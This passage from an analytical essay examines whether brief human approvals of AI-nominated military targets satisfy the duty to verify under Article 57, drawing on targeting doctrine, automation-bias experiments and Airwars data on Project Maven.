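Major Casey is also an imperfect example for Article 57. The paper presents his problem mainly as one of proportionality and public criticism, but he isn't even certain that the buildings are apartments. Although his lost communications are a good reason for not consulting a lawyer, they don't by themselves give him reason to believe that weapons are inside.

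### The reasonable commander

Courts allow for the difficulty of such decisions by asking what a reasonable person would have done with the information available at the time. Lawyers often trace this approach to the Hostages trial, in which the tribunal acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of one charge because he had honestly, though perhaps wrongly, believed that urgent military necessity justified his decision. The Yugoslavia tribunal used a more demanding test in *Galić* (2003), a case about the siege of Sarajevo. It asked what a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected.

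The Yugoslavia tribunal applied this test to proportionality in *Galić*. Dorsey, also discussing proportionality, describes the standard as what a trained and competent commander would decide in similar conditions. The tribunal asked a comparable question about a target's status in *Karadžić*, so the standard matters for verification too.

The standard may change as practice changes. If most commanders train with software that proposes hundreds of targets an hour, and approve each one in seconds, a court that compares one commander with the others may find nothing unusual. Human Rights Watch warns that the standard of civilian protection could fall in this way. Dorsey adds that commanders who repeatedly follow a machine's recommendations may lose some of their ability to judge for themselves. The average commander would then be a worse guide to what is reasonable.

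A similar change may already have happened with estimates of civilian deaths. Dorsey describes the "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", a number some armed forces have used to decide who must approve a strike. If the expected deaths are below the number, an officer may be able to go ahead without higher approval or further legal steps. The number is policy, but she warns that it can replace the case-by-case judgement the law requires. A standard review time of 20 seconds could gain the same authority simply because everyone uses it.

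Modirzadeh sees a broader attempt to change what counts as reasonable. She says the lawyers preparing for large-scale war rely on familiar rules, such as judging commanders by what they knew at the time, but treat the legal minimum as all that anyone may expect. Some also argue that people outside the chain of command lack the information to judge an attack. If that view prevailed, the forces that adopted a faster practice would alone decide whether it was reasonable.

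Pede and Hayden worry about drift in the opposite direction, in which the restraint American forces showed for policy reasons could "ripen into state practice" and eventually become binding law. Both sides therefore think what armed forces do now will affect what the law later requires of them.

Neither kind of drift is automatic. A common practice becomes lawful through custom only if states also accept it as law. A court can compare a commander with other officers, but it can also ask whether a reasonable commander would have set up a process that allowed 20 seconds for each person. Few targeting decisions reach a court, though, so armed forces will often apply the standard to themselves.

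One practitioner whom Modirzadeh quotes wants commanders to have as much legal freedom as possible in a major war, but concedes that some protective steps from the counterterrorism years "may even be legally required because they are feasible". A practice that began as policy can therefore become a legal duty in a particular operation if the force has the time and means to follow it.

### Add staff, slow down or review less

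If a force has more targets than its reviewers can handle, it can add reviewers, strike fewer targets in the same time, or spend less time reviewing each one. Article 57 doesn't expressly rank these options, but its wording and the related rules don't treat them equally.

Adding reviewers and slowing down both preserve the review, and the choice between them is largely a military one. A force that has qualified people available can move them to target review. A force that doesn't have them can slow down, because Article 57 doesn't oblige anyone to carry out an attack. Human Rights Watch wants states to require that the speed and scale of AI-supported operations stay within what users can mentally handle. That is a policy demand, but slowing down is also the obvious way to comply with the existing rule when there are too few reviewers.

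Of the three options, only reviewing less reduces the protection of the people on the list. Under Wolf's test, it can still be lawful if the extra minutes would bring almost no benefit, as with a tank that the reviewer can see clearly. It may also be lawful if a delay would seriously endanger troops or civilians and no other staff are available. Even then, the force must presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, so it can't use a shortage of time to make up for missing evidence.

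The importance of the target also affects whether a force can plead lack of time, but Wolf's comparison does not support the Israeli officer who thought junior members weren't worth the time. If a target has little military value, the force loses little by postponing the strike, while a mistake would harm a civilian just as much, so the target's low value is a reason to wait until someone has time to check it.

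A force that pleads lack of time should be able to explain what it would have lost by waiting and why it could not find more reviewers. It could easily explain this if the target was a rocket crew preparing to fire. If the target was a suspected messenger who sleeps at the same address every night, it would have to explain why the strike could not wait until the next day.

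## Does the answer change between planned and urgent strikes?

The duty to verify is the same for planned and urgent strikes, but what it requires depends on the time available and how clearly a reviewer can see the target's military role. A crew facing a launcher that is about to fire may only be able to look at it for a few seconds, while staff who have had a man's name for weeks can do far more. Software has made it common to mix the two, with a system listing people in bulk and the force striking each person at short notice once it has located them.

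### Planned strikes

In deliberate targeting, staff do most of the verification by working on a file. NATO requires an electronic folder for each target, which staff fill with intelligence from all sources and keep afterwards as an operational record. Analysts describe the target and its function, and consider how the enemy might compensate for losing it.

The doctrine sets no minimum time for this. Under it, the work can go very quickly for an obvious military objective, but should take more time and more intelligence if the target is complex or close to civilian buildings. For example, the work might take an afternoon for a fuel depot inside an air base and several weeks for a flat in an apartment block.

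Quality control gives people outside the original team a chance to disagree. Intelligence staff coordinate it at least one level of command above the joint force, and they look for agreement in the wider intelligence community about what the target does. Validation then covers the credibility of the sources as well as the law, so a board that checks only whether the target would be lawful if the folder were correct has not completed validation.

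Once the commander approves the final, prioritised list, staff divide it among the air, land and other commands, so a unit may receive a target that it did not nominate and knows only from the folder. Because each successive list records an earlier decision, a target near the end of the process can look well examined even if nobody examined it well. NATO tells these commands to ensure that any target they pass down has been validated and approved, but adds that lower commanders keep their own legal responsibilities.

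The last check is positive identification, for which the crew may rely on sight, electronic signals, systems that distinguish friendly aircraft from hostile ones, or biometric data. In Sari's view, this check completes the attacker's duty to verify in a planned strike because it connects the description in the folder to a real person or object.

That works only if the crew confirms the target's function as well as its location. Sari cites the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, who observes that a force can sometimes make a formal positive identification from a single source that doesn't show whether the object is a lawful target. For example, a radio signal from the expected coordinates may confirm that a transmitter is there without showing who uses it.

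### Urgent strikes

Dynamic targeting covers targets that the force wants to strike in the current period of operations, usually 24 hours. An urgent strike can follow months of work on the target or none, because some of these targets are already on the joint target list but were not selected for attack, some are still in development, and others are unexpected.

The procedure has seven steps:

1. **Find.** Staff detect something and decide whether it deserves further attention.
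2. **Fix.** They point sensors at it, combine the results with other intelligence to identify and locate it, and work out how long they have to act.
3. **Track.** They watch it continuously, to maintain positive identification and to learn how civilians nearby move around.
4. **Target.** They check the rules of engagement and the expected civilian harm, choose a weapon and obtain final approval.
5. **Engage.** The force attacks while staff continue to monitor the target.
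6. **Exploit.** The force uses any opportunity that the strike has created.
7. **Assess.** Staff examine the results and consider whether to attack again.

The last two steps come too late to protect anyone from the first attack, though they may reveal a mistake before the force repeats it. The table compares how the two procedures cover Sari's four steps of verification.

| Step of verification | Planned strike | Urgent strike |
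|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Analysts build a folder in stages | Staff combine live sensor data with existing intelligence |
| Assessing reliability | Quality control under a higher headquarters | No separate step |
| Legal characterisation | A board validates the target and the commander later approves the strike | One decision at the "target" step |
| Individuation | Positive identification shortly before firing | Positive identification early on, which tracking maintains until the attack |

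The legal assessment is shorter for urgent strikes because, as Sari explains, a single decision replaces those of the board and the joint force commander, and a single team often handles the whole sequence. He also quotes US doctrine from 2018, which accepts that staff might not describe urgent targets in as much detail as planned ones.

Quality control seems to be weakened most when a strike is urgent. NATO doctrine still requires staff to complete the development and validation of an unexpected target, and it treats quality control as part of development, but none of the seven steps is devoted to that check. Staff can compare one sensor with another during "fix", which gives some protection against a faulty image but less against a false assumption that all the staff share.

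The urgent procedure is stronger in one respect, because someone watches the target from the time staff identify it until the attack. In a planned strike, the building itself may go unobserved between the last photograph and the crew's arrival.

Much of the speed is also supposed to come from preparation. NATO expects the commander to decide in advance which kinds of target count as especially urgent, who may approve a strike on them and how certain the identification must be. Identifying a target in a town may require data from several sensors or sources. The commander may accept a higher risk and order an attack as soon as staff detect the target, but only if the attack complies with the law of armed conflict.

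NATO has another category, combat engagement, for fighting so immediate that neither procedure is feasible. The soldiers on the spot then make the whole decision.

### Why the same duty demands different amounts of work

A review lasting seconds is easiest to justify when the target is a launcher raising its rockets, because its military role is visible and people may die if the strike is delayed. If the launcher has only just come out of hiding, nobody could have examined it earlier.

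The opposite is true for a man whom a system put on a list five weeks ago. Nothing about his appearance shows whether he belongs to an armed group, but the force has had five weeks to find out, even if a reviewer had only 20 seconds to look at his file that evening.

In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, makes a similar distinction for military reasons. He argues that machines may need to act faster than people against incoming missiles or drone swarms, where survival depends on seconds. For deliberate strikes, he wants to keep "the right parts" of the process slow. He also points out that in American dynamic targeting, the analyst who finds a target is rarely the commander who authorises the attack. A second person can therefore remain involved even when time is short, though small units may not have one to spare.

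A short timetable doesn't always mean that the target is urgent. Talbert opens with a scene in which aircraft have only minutes of fuel left when an AI system highlights a single building. The fuel shortage limits those aircraft, but the building will still be there when others arrive. Unless something inside is about to move or be used, the force would lose little by having someone check the building before sending another flight.

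The "fix" step helps distinguish planned strikes from urgent ones because it requires staff to work out how much time they have for each target. A 20-second review uses half the available time if they have 40 seconds, but is hard to describe as everything feasible if they have six hours. Setting a standard review time for every target would make that estimate pointless.

### Listed in bulk, struck at short notice

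NATO doctrine already allows a force to plan a strike without setting a time. Staff prepare an attack on an "on-call" target, such as a mobile missile battery, and wait until they locate it. The strike then normally follows the urgent procedure. This can be sound because, under the doctrine, an on-call target has passed through quality control and validation like any other planned target. When the battery appears, staff only have to confirm that it is the right one and that nothing relevant has changed.

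The Israeli practice that +972 Magazine reported had the same second stage, an alert when a listed man reached home. But if the only check before he was listed was that he was male, he entered the urgent procedure without the preparatory work that justifies treating a target as on call.

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, use the reported Israeli practice as a case study. They argue that decision-support systems increasingly help identify, select and nominate targets, and that this can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. Bulk listing carries this risk because it settles each person's status before anyone considers a particular strike.

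Positive identification can then fail to catch a classification based on weak evidence. The telephone provides evidence of the man's location, but the reviewer may have no evidence of his function except his place on the list. The final check then confirms where the listed man is without testing whether he belongs on the list.

An officer with ten minutes to decide on an urgent strike may be unable to investigate someone's links to an armed group. But the short deadline limits only what is feasible after the alert. It doesn't explain why nobody investigated the person in the preceding weeks, and urgency is a weak excuse when the force created it.

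A better defence is that a force cannot be expected to investigate tens of thousands of people when it will only ever locate some of them. That justifies leaving a person uninvestigated until the force intends to strike them, but the force still has to investigate after the alert arrives and before it attacks. If there isn't enough time, the force can use the first alert to start the investigation and strike after a later one.

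Waiting will sometimes be dangerous, for example if the man is about to lead an attack. In that case, the intelligence about his preparations is also recent evidence of his role, and may be better evidence than the original score. An alert that he has come home for the night is not evidence of his role.

Forces can also change the order of the steps. NATO's special operations forces commonly use a cycle that starts with "find, fix, finish". This cycle can suit networks of people, and it allows forces to seek approval after detecting a target. Whoever approves the strike can then consider the latest information about the person. With bulk listing, the decision about a person's status may be weeks old by the time forces locate him.

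### How long does an earlier verification last?

None of the rules Sari collects sets a number of days or weeks after which a verification expires. The British manual calls for constant review in response to new information and changing circumstances. The Danish manual requires sufficiently current intelligence to support a listing, and continual reassessment until the attack. Norway's rule requires attackers to identify a person again if they lose sight of him or otherwise come to doubt where he is.

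These approaches address different problems. A rule that depends on new information is of little use if nobody is collecting any, because the file will stay the same even when the facts change. Denmark's wording is better suited to that problem, since intelligence can become too old even if nothing has contradicted it. Norway's rule protects against striking the wrong person, but following the right man with a drone for a week may not show whether he has left the group.

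Other authorities also give no figure for how recent the information must be. Sari quotes the Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein, who wants it "collated and interpreted just prior to the execution of the attack". The ICRC says that those responsible must collect and analyse information up to the launch of the attack. Its commentary on the 1973 draft gave two reasons for a separate duty on those who carry out an attack: the earlier observations may have been partly wrong, and circumstances may since have changed profoundly. For autonomous weapons, a study by SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, treats it as an open question how long an assessment remains valid after someone activates the system.

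The sensible test is probably how quickly each fact can change, and the facts in a single file may change at very different rates. A runway stays in the same place for years. A workshop may change hands in a month, and the outdated record on the school in Minab shows the same problem over a longer period. A man's membership of a group may last for years or end in an afternoon, and he may be in a particular room for only minutes. Even when an alert about his location is recent, the rest of his file may be out of date.

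Some invented figures show how even slow change adds up. Suppose that 90% of the telephones on a list belong to real members on the day a force compiles it, and that each month 5% of those members pass their telephones to civilians. After three months, the share of telephones still in members' hands is:

0.90 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.77

Nearly a quarter of the telephones would then lead to civilians, compared with a tenth at the start. A force that relied on its original accuracy test would not notice the increase.

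Rechecking what has changed can't correct a poor first check. If nobody ever established that a man belonged to the group, finding that nothing has changed since he was listed is no evidence that he belongs to it. The earlier work saves time later only if it was adequate at the time.

### A workshop, a lorry and a man at home

Suppose a board validated a drone-repair workshop on an industrial estate as a target five weeks ago, and the force plans to bomb it tonight. Staff have had ample time to order a new image and look for recent military deliveries. If the target folder shows that an analyst did both yesterday, the final reviewer may need less than a minute to compare the address, coordinates and dates. The reviewer can see just as quickly if the newest evidence is five weeks old, in which case the strike should wait for a new image.

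A report that the enemy is moving out tonight would make the strike more urgent, but would also raise doubts about the target. Once the repair teams and their equipment have gone, the building may no longer be a military objective. The force would need to know whether the teams and equipment were still there.

Suppose software labels a lorry on drone video as a rocket launcher. If the crew stops and raises the launch tubes, a reviewer may have only a few seconds but may not need any longer. If the lorry keeps driving with a tarpaulin over the back, its role is much less clear, and the operator can usually keep watching while an analyst traces where it came from.

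The lorry then enters an underpass, and two similar lorries come out. Nobody knows which of them the software scored earlier. Tracking has failed, and so has the positive identification that depended on it. The Norwegian rule concerns people, but its reasoning applies equally here, so the force has to identify the vehicle again before it fires.

The third case is the van driver, whom a system scored at 87 because of his calls and his stops at a weapons store. A reviewer accepted him five weeks ago after hearing a male voice. At 22:40 tonight his phone arrives at his home address, and past records suggest it will leave at about six in the morning.

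The force therefore has roughly seven hours, although the alert may make it feel like minutes. Staff could use that time to find out what he delivers. If they learn that it is bread, they should remove him from the list. If they find nothing either way, the evidence is no stronger than it was five weeks ago, even though morning is closer.

If an analyst had investigated the man the week before and established from independent sources that he assembled bombs for the group, the reviewer that night would mainly need to know whether he was the person in the house and whether anything had changed since. Other staff would estimate the danger to his family and neighbours. Confirming his presence could take seconds if an operator had followed him to the door, but it would take longer if the only evidence came from his telephone.

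## How many errors can a person catch in a few seconds?

In a few seconds, a reviewer can catch many errors that are visible on the screen, such as a box that labels a bus as a rocket launcher, but very few errors that only off-screen evidence would reveal. No armed force seems to have published how many errors its reviewers catch on a real target list, so any estimate has to rely on arithmetic, laboratory experiments and a little evidence from the field.

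### The reviewer as a filter

A reviewer acts as a filter between the machine's list and the list of approved targets. How well the filter works depends on three quantities. Let e be the share of the machine's nominations that are false positives, which the force largely sets through its choice of features and threshold. Let d be the detection rate, the share of those false positives that the reviewer rejects, and let r be the share of correct nominations that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The share of errors among the approved targets is then:

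e(1 − d) ÷ [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − r)]

The formula divides the number of false positives that get through by the number of all nominations that get through. The table applies it to 1,000 nominated people, of whom 100 are civilians, using invented values for d and r.

| Reviewer | d | r | Civilians approved | Real targets approved | Error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone | 0% | 0% | 100 | 900 | 10% |
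| Glances at each name | 5% | 0% | 95 | 900 | 9.5% |
| Rejects one in ten at random | 10% | 10% | 90 | 810 | 10% |
| Examines each case | 60% | 5% | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |

The random reviewer removes civilians and real targets in the same proportion, so the approved list is no more accurate than the original. A reviewer improves the list's accuracy only if d is greater than r.

A high rejection rate therefore does not prove that a reviewer examined each case. The reviewer who examines each case rejects 105 of the 1,000 names, and the one who rejects names at random rejects 100. To tell them apart, someone would have to check how many of the rejected names were wrongly nominated.

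Wrongly rejecting real targets slightly raises the share of errors on the approved list, but it doesn't add any civilians to the list. The direct harm is to the attacker's military effort, although a fighter who escapes may later kill someone.

The formula also implies a limit on the check for a male voice that the Israeli officer B. described, because that check can catch only false positives who are women. If women make up one in 20 of the false positives, d can't exceed 5%, however long the officer listens.

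### Why the same evidence rarely reveals the mistake

A reviewer who sees only the information the machine used will tend to catch few of its errors, because the machine has already sorted people by that information. A civilian gets onto the list when his records resemble a fighter's, and a reviewer who reads those records will see the same resemblance. To tell a civilian van driver from a member of the group, the reviewer needs a fact that differs between them, such as what is in the van.

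Sometimes the reviewer already knows such a fact. An analyst who grew up in the area might recognise a suspicious telephone number as a taxi firm's. This is still new information, even though it comes from the analyst's memory and not from a database.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured how much extra information helped an AI model find errors. The model checked drafts that gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, and it could look up a limited number of lines in their published accounts. The researchers tested each limit on 25 drafts with a planted error. The model caught none of the errors without a look-up, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. A single look-up chosen at random would have found the error only 15% of the time, so choosing well helped. The experiment did not test people, but they too cannot spot a plausible wrong figure without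 something to compare it with.

People do much better when everything they need to compare is on the screen. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse-gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each screen also contained the original table and the rules for what counted as a valid figure. Participants caught 82% of simple slips, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors they could spot only by understanding the rules.

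If 10% of a list is wrong and the reviewer never rejects a correct entry, catching 82% of the errors would leave about 2% of the approved entries wrong. Catching 31% would leave about 7% wrong. A set of coordinates that doesn't match the target folder resembles the confused digits. Misjudging whether a man who brings bread to a weapons store belongs to the armed group is more like the errors that participants usually missed. They spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the later screens.

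Even experts can miss most errors. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether these were false statements or important omissions. Omissions matter in targeting too, because a target file can be accurate in every line and still not mention that a school has opened in the building.

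### Following wrong advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, may also cause reviewers to miss errors they could have caught. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described it in the 1990s, and much of the early research concerned aviation.

The most direct evidence about soldiers comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026). The study compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most trials they then received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers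 randomised whether the advice was right.

When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3% of trials and the public did so in 18.2%. These figures adjust for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. The paper also gives lower figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, which seem to count the same mistake as a share of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong.

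The cadets also responded more sensibly than the public to information about the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of trials when told that it had been tested extensively and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way, while the public switched at almost the same rate in both cases.

These results don't establish that officers would catch more than 90% of the errors on a target list, because the participants gave their own answer before they saw any advice, whereas a reviewer of machine-nominated targets usually starts with the machine's answer. In the trials behind these figures, participants could also see all the features they needed. Kahn and colleagues think military education probably helped the cadets, but their design can't prove it, partly because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Experienced officers might do better or worse than the cadets.

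Two earlier experiments found far more deference. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission with 135 people, repeated with 423 others. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could then change their answer.

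When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58.3% of the time in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. Their initial answers were right in 72.1% and 65.0% of trials, but their accuracy after the robot disagreed was 53.8% and 41.3%. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures.

The difference between the two studies may come from what people could check. The cadets could study the shape of a wing, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory of something they had seen briefly. Those who were less sure of that memory were more likely to defer to the machine. The samples and tasks also differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. But a reviewer who has only a name and a score is more like Holbrook's participants than like the cadets.

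A low detection rate can also result from orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that if a force's procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than they should, the fault lies with senior officers, not the psychology of the person at the screen. Training B. to be more sceptical would have changed little if the army still let him approve any junior target who was male.

Kahn and colleagues doubt the reports that Lavender's operators had only seconds to decide. They cite a December 2024 Washington Post article and say the system's use instead reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. They make the point only in a footnote, which is a weak basis for setting aside B.'s first-hand account. Both explanations could also be true, since commanders who accept a high error rate have less reason to give reviewers time.

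### Time pressure and the effort of rejecting

The evidence is mixed on whether people in a hurry accept more wrong advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later using an AI's estimates, with limited time for half of the images. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in about 7% of cases.

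The time limit didn't make this happen more often, but it did make the experts rely more on the AI, and their mistakes were larger when they followed it. More experienced participants relied on it less. Overall, the AI improved the experts' accuracy and reduced the harm time pressure did to their work. Rosbach and colleagues note that some earlier experiments found more reliance on automation under time pressure and others found less.

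These results provide limited reassurance about target reviews that last seconds. Even a hurried pathologist has the tissue on the screen, but a hurried target reviewer may never see the evidence that matters, because opening a second database takes longer than the whole review.

In the emissions experiment, participants who spent more time on the task missed fewer errors, after the researchers adjusted for other differences between them. They also rejected more correct figures, so both d and r were higher. In a simple comparison, time and accuracy were not linked, which suggests that extra time helps only if people use it to check something.

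Beck and colleagues also varied how much effort it took to reject a figure. Half the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy barely changed. A targeting system could have a similar effect if approving a target takes one click and rejecting it requires a written explanation.

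A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference, but people who were favourable towards AI missed more of its errors than sceptics did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this experiment in its discussion of automation bias and concludes that the strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

### When the machine is usually right

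People may become worse at noticing a machine's errors as the machine becomes more accurate. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) asked online participants to look for a perfect letter T among similar shapes on a cloudy background. A simulated algorithm drew a box around what it identified as the T, and the researchers varied its accuracy from 50% to 95%. Participants were less likely to notice the algorithm's errors when its accuracy was very high.

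Participants found it much easier to reject a box around the wrong shape than to find a T that the algorithm had missed. This is encouraging for catching false positives, because the box shows the reviewer which object to check. But participants could see whether a shape's crossbar was in the middle, whereas a reviewer can't see from a drone image whether a man belongs to an armed group.

People also often miss things that they rarely find, according to earlier research summarized in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. In cancer screening and airport baggage checks, fewer than 1% of cases contain what the searcher is looking for, as Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

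The effect of an aid's reliability varies. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants rejected wrong advice less often from a more reliable aid when the aid gave them the most information about its reasoning, but reliability had no significant effect across all conditions.

The formula can be used to estimate the combined effect of a more accurate machine and a less attentive reviewer. Suppose that e falls from 10% to 5%, that d falls from 40% to 20% because errors are rarer, and that r is zero. The error share among approved targets drops from about 6% to 4%, but it would have dropped to 3% if the reviewer had stayed as alert. The new machine is still an improvement if the list stays the same length. If the force uses it to produce 2,000 names instead of 1,000, however, the number of civilians approved as targets rises from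 60 with the old machine to 80 with the new one.

### Distrust, and the errors people make alone

People also reject correct machine advice, which is called algorithm aversion. This raises r in the filter. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public each rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was more common than automation bias.

That figure probably overstates the distrust. According to the paper, it covers trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But the cadets' total is 516 trials, and there were only about 520 easier trials with AI advice of any kind, so the total seems to include trials in which the AI and the cadet agreed. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

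Other research supports the general point better. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that people depend more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* similarly reports that people often underestimate imperfect aids, perhaps because they expect machines to be flawless and overreact to a mistake. It also cites evidence that an aid less than about 70–75% reliable may be worse than none. Matzen and colleagues found that even very poor aids helped, though their participants could easily check the answer.

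Scepticism protects civilians when a machine proposes an attack, but it can kill them when the machine's output is a reason not to attack. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

Analysts working alone also make mistakes, so removing the software would not eliminate errors. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* reports that, in US military testing as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts about 84%. Maven's first models were less than 30% accurate in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%, according to Manson's book *Project Maven*, as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian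 Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

All these figures predate the Iran campaign and may not describe the version of Maven that US forces used there. They also concern recognition, such as telling a lorry from a tree, and not whether the lorry is a lawful target. Finally, they compare people with the machine and do not show what share of its errors people catch.

Even an imperfect human check can be very valuable if it is independent. Suppose that 40% of a system's nominations are wrong, and that an analyst examines each object independently and judges it correctly 84% of the time, whether or not it is a real target. The analyst then rejects 84% of the wrong nominations (d) and 16% of the correct ones (r), so the share of errors among accepted nominations falls from 40% to about 11%. If the analyst clicks "accept" each time, it stays at 40%.

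### From the laboratory to a target list

Many experiments on automation bias probably exaggerate it, because the participants have little reason to care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. In several of the nine, paid online workers did unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker in studies where experts did something close to their real work, and these included all four that found no evidence of the bias.

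Officers who know that a mistake could kill a family may be more careful than online volunteers. Even in Holbrook's simulation, participants were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. But the physicians who missed most of the planted errors were also experts doing a familiar kind of task, so professional experience doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will catch mistakes.

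Some features of targeting make errors harder to catch than in a laboratory. Experimenters know the right answer, but a force may never learn whether the man it killed was a fighter, so its reviewers have little chance to learn from their mistakes. They may also review dozens of names a day for weeks, and an enemy may be trying to deceive them.

The civilian results are therefore a better guide to which errors people miss than to how many. A trained reviewer can probably reject an obviously mislabelled vehicle in a few seconds. But people with more time and the relevant evidence have often missed most errors comparable to wrongly inferring that someone belongs to a group, so a reviewer with neither seems unlikely to do better.

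### Somalia before and after Maven

The available field data leave most of the important questions open. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, Shabibi (2026) compared civilian harm in Somalia before and after December 2017, when the US military reportedly introduced Maven's computer vision there. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings, Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

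Most of the threefold rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The actual rate was 0.52, about a third higher. Maven may have contributed to both increases, since one of its aims was to find more targets faster.

Other changes could also explain the rise. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the requirement of near certainty for strikes there. The administration also let officers lower down the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. The study has no comparison group that went through these changes without Maven. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Shabibi couldn't compare them with strikes that didn't.

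The figures also can't be used to judge the reviewers, because they include bystanders who died near a correctly identified target and don't record what anyone checked before a strike or for how long. Shabibi fairly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, but the data don't show that it increased harm either. In response to questions from Airwars and The Intercept, Palantir said that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war.

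One case in the investigation shows that a machine can detect an object correctly without establishing that anyone may attack it. In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, who survived but lost an arm, later said that he and his two friends were farm labourers on their way home. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was to treat it as a threat.

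Even in an acknowledged case, the military may not be able to say what the software did. After American strikes in Iraq in February 2024, a senior official at US Central Command said Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. But when asked about AI use in those strikes, Central Command said it "did not know", according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026). A force that doesn't record which targets its software proposed can't work out how often the software was wrong, or how many of those errors the reviewers caught.

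## Is an approval that only ratifies the machine's choice unlawful in itself?

Lawyers disagree about this. Neither Article 57 nor any other rule in the Protocol expressly forbids an approval that only ratifies the machine's choice, so the answer depends on whether a person must assess the target or whether a process that assesses it properly is enough. On either reading, a force that could have arranged a real review but didn't has usually failed to do everything feasible, which limits the practical effect of the disagreement.

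### What makes an approval a rubber stamp

The Protocol does not use the term "rubber-stamping", which is better defined by what the reviewer does than by how long the review takes. Reviewers rubber-stamp a target if they have no access to the evidence, have no real power to refuse, or do not assess the individual case. A reviewer who sees only a name and a score has almost nothing to assess, even with an hour to do it. One who has the full file but must approve everyone above a certain score can't change the outcome. One who has both the file and the authority to refuse may still approve each target without reading the file.

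An analyst can approve a target quickly and still have checked it, for example by seeing a launcher raise its tubes. Frequent agreement with the machine is also weak evidence that an analyst isn't checking, since a careful reviewer would approve 100 correct nominations in a row.

Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, cites the reported 20-second checks in Gaza as a sign that people's cognitive role there was very limited. The officer B. could reject a name if the target turned out to be a woman, but he accepted the machine's answer on whether a man belonged to Hamas, so his approval added no check on the point that mattered most legally.

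Commanders who sign after an analyst has investigated the target are in a different position from those who only ratify the machine's choice, because they also rely on the analyst's finding. But if the analyst merely copied the machine's score into the file, no human has assessed the target, even though two people have signed.

### An analysis, whoever performs it

Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that Article 57 does not require human judgement in targeting decisions. In his view, the rules "prescribe a particular analysis that must be completed", and machines may one day complete it as well as people or better. He writes about autonomous weapons, but his reading of Article 57 applies equally to approving a machine-nominated target.

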